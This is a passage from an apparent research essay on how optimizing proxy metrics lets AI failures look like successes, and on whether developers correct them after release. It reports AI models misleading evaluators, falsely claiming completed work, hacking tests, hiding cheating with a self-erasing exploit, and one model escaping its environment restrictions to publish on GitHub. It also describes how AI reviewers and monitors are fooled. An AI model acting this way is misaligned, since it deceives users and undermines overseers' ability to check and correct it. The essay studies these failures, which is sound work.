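| Highest possible proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. A weak optimizer that only reached the second row would do what the designer wanted, and the designer might conclude that the proxy was sound. A stronger optimizer raises the proxy further, but the true value falls below its starting point.

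The theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. It also assumes that the goal stays fixed, which company metrics often don't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can guarantee improvement up to a point, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. But in their model the person sees every attribute before choosing the next proxy, whereas a company that knows its product mainly through its metrics doesn't see the attributes they omit.

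Even a small error in the proxy can stop a capable agent from reaching the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also pays a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step towards the final one. Suppose the final goal pays 100 and is followed by 999 steps that pay nothing, for an average of 0.1 per step. An agent that stays at the intermediate goal collects 5 at every step. An agent that makes mistakes might still reach the final goal now and then, but one that maximizes its average proxy reward never will.

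These models explain how better optimization can do harm. They can't predict how capable a real system would have to be before that happened.

### Early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes in simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood sugar control and a video game. Five of the nine flawed proxy rewards they wrote produced agents that did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five cases the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the models reached a certain size.

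In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller models let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the cars on the ramp so that everyone else could drive faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one car merges and all 20 cars then drive at 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If that car stays stopped on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 100 km/h, the average rises to 95 km/h, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

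A developer who extrapolated from the smaller models would not have expected the larger ones to do harm. Checking whether the proxy tracked the true reward would not have given much warning either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where larger models did harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but on at least one task each detector did only slightly better than chance, or worse than chance.

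Four of the nine flawed proxies did no such harm. In the video game, larger models that were rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points. Some of the harm depends on what the researchers chose as the true goal. In the blood sugar simulation, larger models lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had chosen low cost as the true goal. The agents were small networks, each trained for a single task, so the sudden shifts may not carry over to language models.

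Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a language model's mistakes harder to see. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and could run tests on the programs.

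| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Users' votes on Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

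The answers became hardly any more correct. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

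Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models improved, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the flawed reward, rather than training itself, seems to have caused most of the problem.

The experiment compared the same models before and after training, so it measured the effect of more optimization, not of a stronger model. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors, but many chatbot users probably spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

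### Stronger and weaker models on the same jobs

OverclaimBench, the benchmark in which agents review folders of files, lets us compare current models of different strengths. The table, calculated from Smyth and colleagues' results, lists each family's models from least to most capable. An agent misled the user if it skipped files and either claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped some.

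| Model | Runs with skipped files | Misleading runs, out of all runs | Misleading runs, out of those with skipped files | Incomplete reviews, out of those with no admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 62% | 83% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 36% | 59% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 40% | 75% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 75% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 74% | 90% | 80% |
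| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 56% | 95% | 58% |

In both families, the most capable model misled users less often than the least capable one, mainly because it skipped files less often. When Luna and Sol skipped files, they hid it at almost the same rate, so nearly all of Sol's improvement came from skipping less often. Fable 5 was somewhat more likely than Sonnet 5 to disclose that it had skipped files, but most of its improvement also came from skipping less often.

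Opus 5 doesn't fit a simple trend. It skipped files more often than Fable 5 but misled users slightly less, because it admitted 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, compared with 13 of 53 for Fable 5. The difference in the share of incomplete reviews that misled users is just under two standard errors, so it could be chance. The way the researchers refined the jobs is unlikely to explain Opus 5's relatively good result, since it should, if anything, have counted against the model.

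Smyth and colleagues conclude that capability did not affect how often incomplete reviews misled the user in either family. Stronger models failed less often on these jobs, but were not clearly better or worse at reporting their failures. As the final column shows, when Fable 5 tells the user of no gap, the review is still incomplete almost half the time, though this is a good deal better than with Sonnet 5.

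Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders in training may have rewarded convincing reports because they couldn't tell whether the models had done the work. Alternatively, they suggest, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then have rewarded a model that learned to do the work and one that learned to report it as done equally, and the two would have behaved differently only when given more tedious tasks.

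### Real coding sessions over time

In ordinary use, false reports have become a larger share of coding agents' failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers objected to or corrected something the agent had done in 16,118 episodes. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

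From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The shares involving false reports and broken instructions both rose, while the share involving faulty code fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can check, more reliably than honest reporting or obedience to a developer's constraints.

False reports can make up a larger share of episodes even as they become less common. Suppose 1,000 messages produce 100 episodes, 15 of them false reports, and a year later another 1,000 messages produce 50 episodes, 12 of them false reports. The share has risen from 15% to 24%, while the number has fallen from 15 to 12.

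Part of the rise may also come from a change in how people use agents. Tang and colleagues found that false reports made up about 20% of the episodes with agents in code editors and 27% of those with agents run from a command line. Command-line agents became more common later in the period, which would raise the overall share even if the agents behaved no differently. The share also rose within each setting, but not by a statistically significant amount.

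The study includes only failures that developers objected to in the conversation. If agents had become better at hiding failures, that alone could have reduced the number of recorded episodes. The logs also mostly lack the information needed to compare models, so the trends can't be attributed to capability.

### Harder tasks

Comparing models on a fixed set of tasks may understate how often stronger models fail in use, because people give them harder work. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research. He uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for a model's tendency to try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. In his experience, it is most common on tasks that are hard to check and near the limit of the model's ability.

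Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that users could interrupt it while it was running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model described its approach as a way to keep old features working. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

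Greenblatt thinks AI output is improving faster in appearance than in substance, especially where it is hard to check. He found that Opus 4.6 left work badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated more. He had also started giving it harder tasks, so he couldn't tell how much of the change was due to the model. His evidence is one expert's experience with unusually demanding projects, and he expects fewer such problems in routine programming with close supervision.

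METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. A simple count would have recorded all of those runs as successes. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid checks on the files.

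METR (2026) also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR normally estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half of the time. For Sol, this estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures a reliable measure of the model's capability.

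Other tests have found no steady increase. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where models hack into simulated systems. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but that more capable models didn't try consistently more or less often. AISI infers that how a developer trains a model matters a lot, not just how capable the model is.

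This is the most direct evidence against the idea that stronger models always cheat more. It is weaker evidence on whether they hide their cheating better, because AISI's figures cover only the attempts its monitor detected. AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites several sources that describe exploits as becoming more complex and involving more steps. Some newer models also detect more often that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

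### Whether checking can keep up

AI can now check far more work than people can. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to read all of their sessions. Its first pass flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected almost half for lack of evidence. Two experts reviewed 200 of those that remained and judged 93% genuine. Tang and colleagues suggest running the same process continuously on live sessions, so that developers would no longer have to rely on ratings or completed tasks. However, their version looks for users' objections, so it would miss failures the user hadn't noticed.

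Detectors that compare an agent's report with the record of its actions don't depend on the user noticing anything. If developers keep improving them, these detectors might catch more false reports even as agents' mistakes become harder for people to spot.

Greenblatt found that separate AI reviewers helped but were easy to fool. They did better when he told them which kind of cheating to look for, which requires someone to have thought of it first. Even with those instructions, some believed a misleading write-up when that kind of cheating had occurred. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.

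Asking a model whether it cheated is also unreliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helped only sometimes, because it often omitted the cheating. MIRI quotes a more encouraging analysis in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, but a monitor that relied on such reasoning would still miss the other 28%.

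Failures are easier to catch when someone can check the result without trusting the agent. In OverclaimBench, a program could do this by searching the record of each run, but only if the agent can't alter that record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Greenblatt expects developers to fix the failures that are easy to notice and measure. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as the original tasks were for the models he described. But he thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on work so hard to judge that experts often disagree.

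The OverclaimBench results give a rough idea of how much worse detection could get before stronger models left users worse off. Sonnet 5 writes 62 misleading reviews in every 100, so a detector that caught 60% of them would miss about 25. Fable 5 writes 40, so the detector could catch as few as 38% of them without missing more than it did with Sonnet 5. If people gave Fable 5 harder jobs and it misled them as often as Sonnet 5 does now, the detector would have to catch 60% again. None of these studies measured whether a detector's success rate falls as the model it checks becomes more capable.

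## What brought each fix, and what that means for correcting AI after release

The table shows how nine failures that deployment metrics registered as successes were discovered, and what happened next. The times are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What rose | Who noticed | What prompted a change | Time taken | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
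| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | User preference and daily return | OpenAI's Model Behavior team, then users | Public complaints | 3 days from full release | Yes, but the restored version may also have flattered users |
| Earlier versions of GPT-4o | Daily users and LM Arena votes | Some employees | OpenAI's work on sycophancy after April 2025 | 15 months from GPT-4o's release to its replacement as default | Partly: subscribers got GPT-4o back for six months |
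| Angry reactions on Facebook | Interaction score | An employee in 2017, data scientists in 2019 | Internal research | 3 years from the first warning | No known reversal |
| Borderline videos on YouTube | Watch time, though YouTube disputes this | Staff, by 2016 | Probably bad press and an advertiser boycott | At least 2 years from the first proposal | Yes, by YouTube's figures |
| Teenagers' public accounts on Instagram | Monthly active teenagers | Staff, by 2019 | Unclear in 2021, probably lawsuits in 2024 | 2 years for some new accounts, 5 for teenagers generally | Yes, and a settlement now requires it |
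| Scam ads at Meta | Ad revenue | Staff | Regulators, in some countries | Still incomplete | Not in China, where banned ads increased again |
| Grok's sexualised images | Downloads and engagement | Safety staff, then the public | Public anger and government investigations | About 2 weeks from the start of the surge | Partly: Americans could still make them in the app |
| Cursor's needless questions | Training reward | Cursor's staff | A falling share of responses with edits | Not published | Not published |
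| Agents' false reports | Logged completions | Users, researchers and developers | Developers' own tests | Still incomplete | No: retraining left many false reports |

In seven of the nine cases, all except Cursor and the agents' false reports, employees warned of the harm or measured it, and the company carried on. The correction loop failed there mainly because the company didn't act on what its staff knew. But staff probably notice problems less often than this count suggests, because journalists and lawyers built several of these cases from documents in which employees described the problem, and the table can't include failures that nobody noticed.

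### Four explanations for when a fix comes

Visible, embarrassing harm prompted the fastest of the fixes with known dates. Anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a silly business idea or of Grok undressing a stranger, and both companies changed something within about two weeks. Embarrassment probably also hastened YouTube's limits on borderline videos. It doesn't explain Facebook's change to the angry reaction well, because that came a year before the public learned of the weights, or Cursor's fix, because Cursor itself revealed the problem. It fits Meta's scam ads worst, since thirteen months after Reuters exposed them, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta was breaking the law.

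Companies may also favour fixes that barely lower their metrics. Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, and it chose the weaker demotion of posts that users called bad for the world because the stronger one reduced sessions. But this doesn't explain the timing, as Facebook could probably have stopped rewarding angry reactions in 2019 with just as little effect on activity. Some companies also made changes they expected to hurt their metrics. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had won its A/B test, and Instagram made teenagers' accounts private despite forecasting that some of them would leave.

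A second measure revealed the problem at Cursor. YouTube staff similarly discovered the problem with clicks in 2012 by looking at what people did after clicking. Meta had plenty of second measures, but none led to a prompt and lasting fix. It estimated its income from scam ads, counted the potentially inappropriate adults it recommended to teenagers, and studied how people felt after a week without Facebook. The GPT-4o update does not fit the Cursor and YouTube pattern well either, because OpenAI has never named an internal measure that moved before users complained.

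Legal pressure best explains the changes that companies most resisted. Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan when the threatened fines exceeded its profits there, and it agreed to limit teenagers' time on its apps during a trial. But no court or regulator forced OpenAI's rollback, Facebook's new weights or Cursor's new reward, and Instagram made some accounts private two years before the states sued. Legal pressure can also produce changes that only look like fixes, as when Meta cleaned up the searches that Japanese regulators were using to judge it.

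These explanations work better in combination. A company has to learn of the harm, and it needs a reason to give up whatever the harm earns. It can learn of the harm from a second measure. Publicity and the law make it more expensive to leave the fault alone, and a cheap fix reduces what the company loses by removing it. Cursor only needed to learn of the harm, because it wanted a model that wrote code. Meta already knew about the scam ads but earned money from them. Better measurement should therefore help most with failures the developer wants to fix, though nine well-documented cases are too few to test this properly.

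Agents' false reports fit none of the four explanations well. Customers complain about them, developers measure them, and OpenAI has trained its models to admit failure. The reports persist at least partly because that training hasn't worked well enough, so a developer also has to know how to make the fix.

### The case for correcting AI after release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, argues for what the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The argument depends on four premises:

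- AI improves gradually enough for the faults of one system to be a guide to those of the next.
- Real use reveals faults that theory and laboratory tests miss.
- The developer recognises these faults and corrects them.
- The harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

OpenAI once expected a sudden leap to world-changing AI, and it initially withheld its early model GPT-2 out of caution. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and focuses mostly on this gradual progress. It argues that if progress is gradual, releasing each system "aids rather than opposes safety". But it calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and says that it may one day have to restrict a dangerous model to trusted users or a secure setting.

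The cases are strong evidence that use reveals faults, but much weaker evidence that developers correct them, since seven of the nine companies or products carried on despite a warning. The evidence is mixed on whether one model's faults predict the next one's. OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools almost exactly, but underestimated its rate of calculator hacking by a factor of about 20.

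Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the burden of proof implied by the post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Metric-positive failures strengthen his objection, because the data a developer collects by default will favour releasing a model that has them, and anyone who opposes the release has to find other evidence.

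Iterative deployment worked better in a much smaller release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company first made it available to its own staff for limited, monitored use. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. In one case it got around the restrictions on its working environment and published a result on GitHub, despite instructions to post results only on Slack.

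OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

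A log of completed tasks would have counted the GitHub post as a success, since the result was a real improvement in training a small language model. OpenAI could catch the problem because it was monitoring what the model did among a limited group of users. This is good evidence for starting small and checking a system's actions, but much weaker evidence for releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people and checking how often they return. The new safeguards covered only some of the company's risks. OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face in the same month that OpenAI published this account.

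Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect time for correction. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Two of them compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The three don't argue specifically for repairing models after release, but if AI's effects take years to spread, people have longer to notice problems and institutions have longer to respond.

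The cases confirm that institutions change slowly, but this slowness also delays corrections. States began negotiating with Meta years after its staff had considered private accounts for teenagers. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people who already use a product. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI system, but OpenAI delivered its flattering update to all of ChatGPT's users in two days.

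Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that doesn't rely on developers alone, with much more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers can protect the victims of scam ads even if Meta doesn't remove the ads. Such defences matter most when a developer won't fix a fault, or can't because people have already downloaded the model.

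### The case against relying on it

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) begins with the same loop, in which engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. He reasons that if this works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives. Most of the danger therefore comes from cases where it doesn't work, and he argues that people who want to reduce the risk should focus on those cases.

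Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loop has an 80% chance of working, which would leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance of failing, which would leave a 30% risk. The total risk is 0.8% + 6%, or 6.8%, and 88% of it comes from the possibility that the loop fails, so the argument can hold even if correction usually works.

Wentworth describes several ways the loop can fail, including incentives that hide the problem. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Cursor's discarded tool calls closely match this example, because Composer learned to produce failures that never counted against it. Wentworth thinks training on human approval also hides problems, because it removes the faults people see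 and favours those they overlook. Experiments by Wen and colleagues support him, since they found that training on approval made wrong answers harder to spot.

But he goes too far in calling this kind of training uniquely terrible. In the same experiments, models trained on correctness misled people far less. Training on feedback from people who have carefully checked the work should be closer to training on correctness than to training on a quick thumbs-up.

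The loop can also fail because nobody asks the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, so its owner shares the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is similar, except that its own rules already prohibited flattery and some of its staff had raised the question. A question may also take too long to answer. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its damage appeared only after decades of widespread use.

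Wentworth concentrates on problems that people can't see, but the most common obstacle in the table was a company that saw a problem and left it alone. He also tends to treat the feedback loop as either working or failing, whereas feedback varies in speed and quality. Cursor usually hears from users within an hour, a change to a social media feed may take a month to show half of its effect on daily use, and feedback on lead took decades. Even within one product, correction can work well for one fault and badly for another.

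Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes how correction could work for years and then stop. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but poorly for helping that person work out which candidate to support. Machine learning widens this gap by trying far more strategies for raising whatever people can measure. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it. Christiano expects this work to eventually become too complex for human reasoning. People would then have to delegate it to systems that also pursue measurable goals.

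His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the steps. The early failures look much like the nine cases. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that bring in no revenue. People respond by penalising an AI whenever its fraud is discovered later, adding more sensors and auditing the auditors. These fixes work, but AI systems gradually take over building and running the sensors, until people can judge a report only by asking another AI. Eventually the system for detecting problems fails, and no report shows the failure.

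Christiano doesn't present this as his forecast. He made alignment somewhat harder than he expects, society more competent, and the outcome worse.

The cases fit the first half of his story. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, Facebook changed its weights and Cursor changed its reward, and each change helped with the fault people had recognised. None of the cases tests the second half, because people could still watch the videos and read the posts or the code. Coding agents come closest to testing it, since their confident reports mislead some automated judges, though newer detectors catch most of the false claims. In its post, OpenAI says it expects more capable AI to help people supervise AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet proved this will work for systems smarter than people.

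### Harm that accumulates and harm that nobody can undo

A late fix can still be valuable if harm builds up gradually. If a fault would do the same amount of damage every year for ten years, fixing it after three years prevents 70% of the damage, and after nine years, 10%. Most of the harms in the table build up like this across a population, so Facebook's and Instagram's changes were worth making even after years of argument.

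After a single irreversible failure, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, a fix is worth nothing. If the risk of such a failure is λ per year, the probability that it happens before a fix at time T is

1 − e^(−λT).

If the risk is 10% a year and the fix takes three years, the cumulative risk is about 26%. A fix in three days, like OpenAI's for GPT-4o, would reduce it to less than 0.1%, but only if something revealed the danger first.

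A good record provides little reassurance about rare disasters. If a system has run for 1,000 days without one, then with 95% confidence the risk is no more than about 0.3% a day. But at 0.3% a day, a disaster within the next 1,000 days would be 95% likely. The calculation also assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries about systems that make themselves useful while people could still recover from their failure, then change their behaviour once recovery is impossible. Their record until then might look excellent. He adds that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of worse ones.

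The two kinds of harm overlap in practice. Rolling back a chatbot protects its next users but does nothing for someone who has already died. Published information is also hard to withdraw. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its model had made without permission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cited it. The idea in the post was harmless, but a dangerous one could spread the same way.

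Gradual harm can also make later correction impossible. In Christiano's slow version of failure, people get richer for a while and reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong, while they steadily lose influence over what happens. They may never all agree at once that they need to act. The argument over Facebook's effect on polarisation shows how long such a disagreement can last, but Facebook could still change its feed at any time. None of the nine cases was irreversible for society as a whole, so even a perfect record of fixing them wouldn't show that correction would work against an irreversible failure.

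### Legal duties to look for harm

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market (Article 72) and to report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73). Both duties could expose harm that a developer's metrics miss.

Both appear to be in force, but they probably bind almost nobody yet. The reporting duty took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the difficulties partly to delays in preparing technical standards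 and setting up national authorities.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which would leave the reporting duty formally in place. But until the classification rules apply, it is unclear which providers would have to comply. The firm's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. None of the nine cases obviously belongs on that list, so these duties may not cover a flattering chatbot or a compulsive feed even after 2028.

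The reporting duty also depends on someone noticing the harm. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the business using the system becomes aware of the incident.

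Monitoring after release is supposed to catch these failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to base their monitoring on a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027. If the template lets a provider rely on ratings, usage and complaints, the provider could follow its plan and still miss most failures that those measures register as success. The template would do more good if it required checks that don't rely on user satisfaction, such as comparing agents' reports with records of what they did or following up with people who use a chatbot heavily.

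A duty that begins with awareness can also make it cheaper not to look. Suppose a hidden harm exists with probability q. Looking for it costs m, and reporting and fixing it costs C. If the company doesn't look, outsiders discover the harm with probability s and the company pays a penalty F. Looking is cheaper only if

m + qC < qsF.

If, for illustration, m were $1 million, q 10%, C $20 million and s 20%, looking would cost $3 million on average, and the penalty would have to exceed $150 million for looking to be worthwhile. A separate penalty for inadequate monitoring would make looking more attractive. So would outside auditors, such as the one who will have access to Meta's data under its settlement with the states.

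The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Grok, are closer to the cases and have applied since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a commitment in the accompanying Code of Practice for models that pose systemic risks. Providers that accept it must track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and correct the causes. act legal adds that the Commission considers it essential to start tracking before an incident happens. Even so, a flattering answer may not look like a serious incident until someone has been seriously harmed.

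The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office act without a report from the provider. The Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. It can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, demand access to a system and inspect the provider's records. A researcher or a former employee could therefore bring it a problem that the provider had missed or ignored, as long as the Act covered the harm.

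Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general-purpose image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider can break this rule without noticing any harm, because the test is what it should have foreseen. This test suits a case like Grok's, where the danger was obvious in advance and staff had warned of it. A similar rule for flattery would be harder to write, because flattery is hard to separate from ordinary politeness.

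California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. These duties apply even if the operator can show that its users are satisfied.

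From July 1, 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Unlike a provider under Article 73, an operator must file a report even if it notices nothing. But it could truthfully report zero referrals, either because no users were in danger or because its detector missed them. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should make a poor detector harder to defend. It requires no similar count of users who have become delusional or emotionally dependent on a chatbot.
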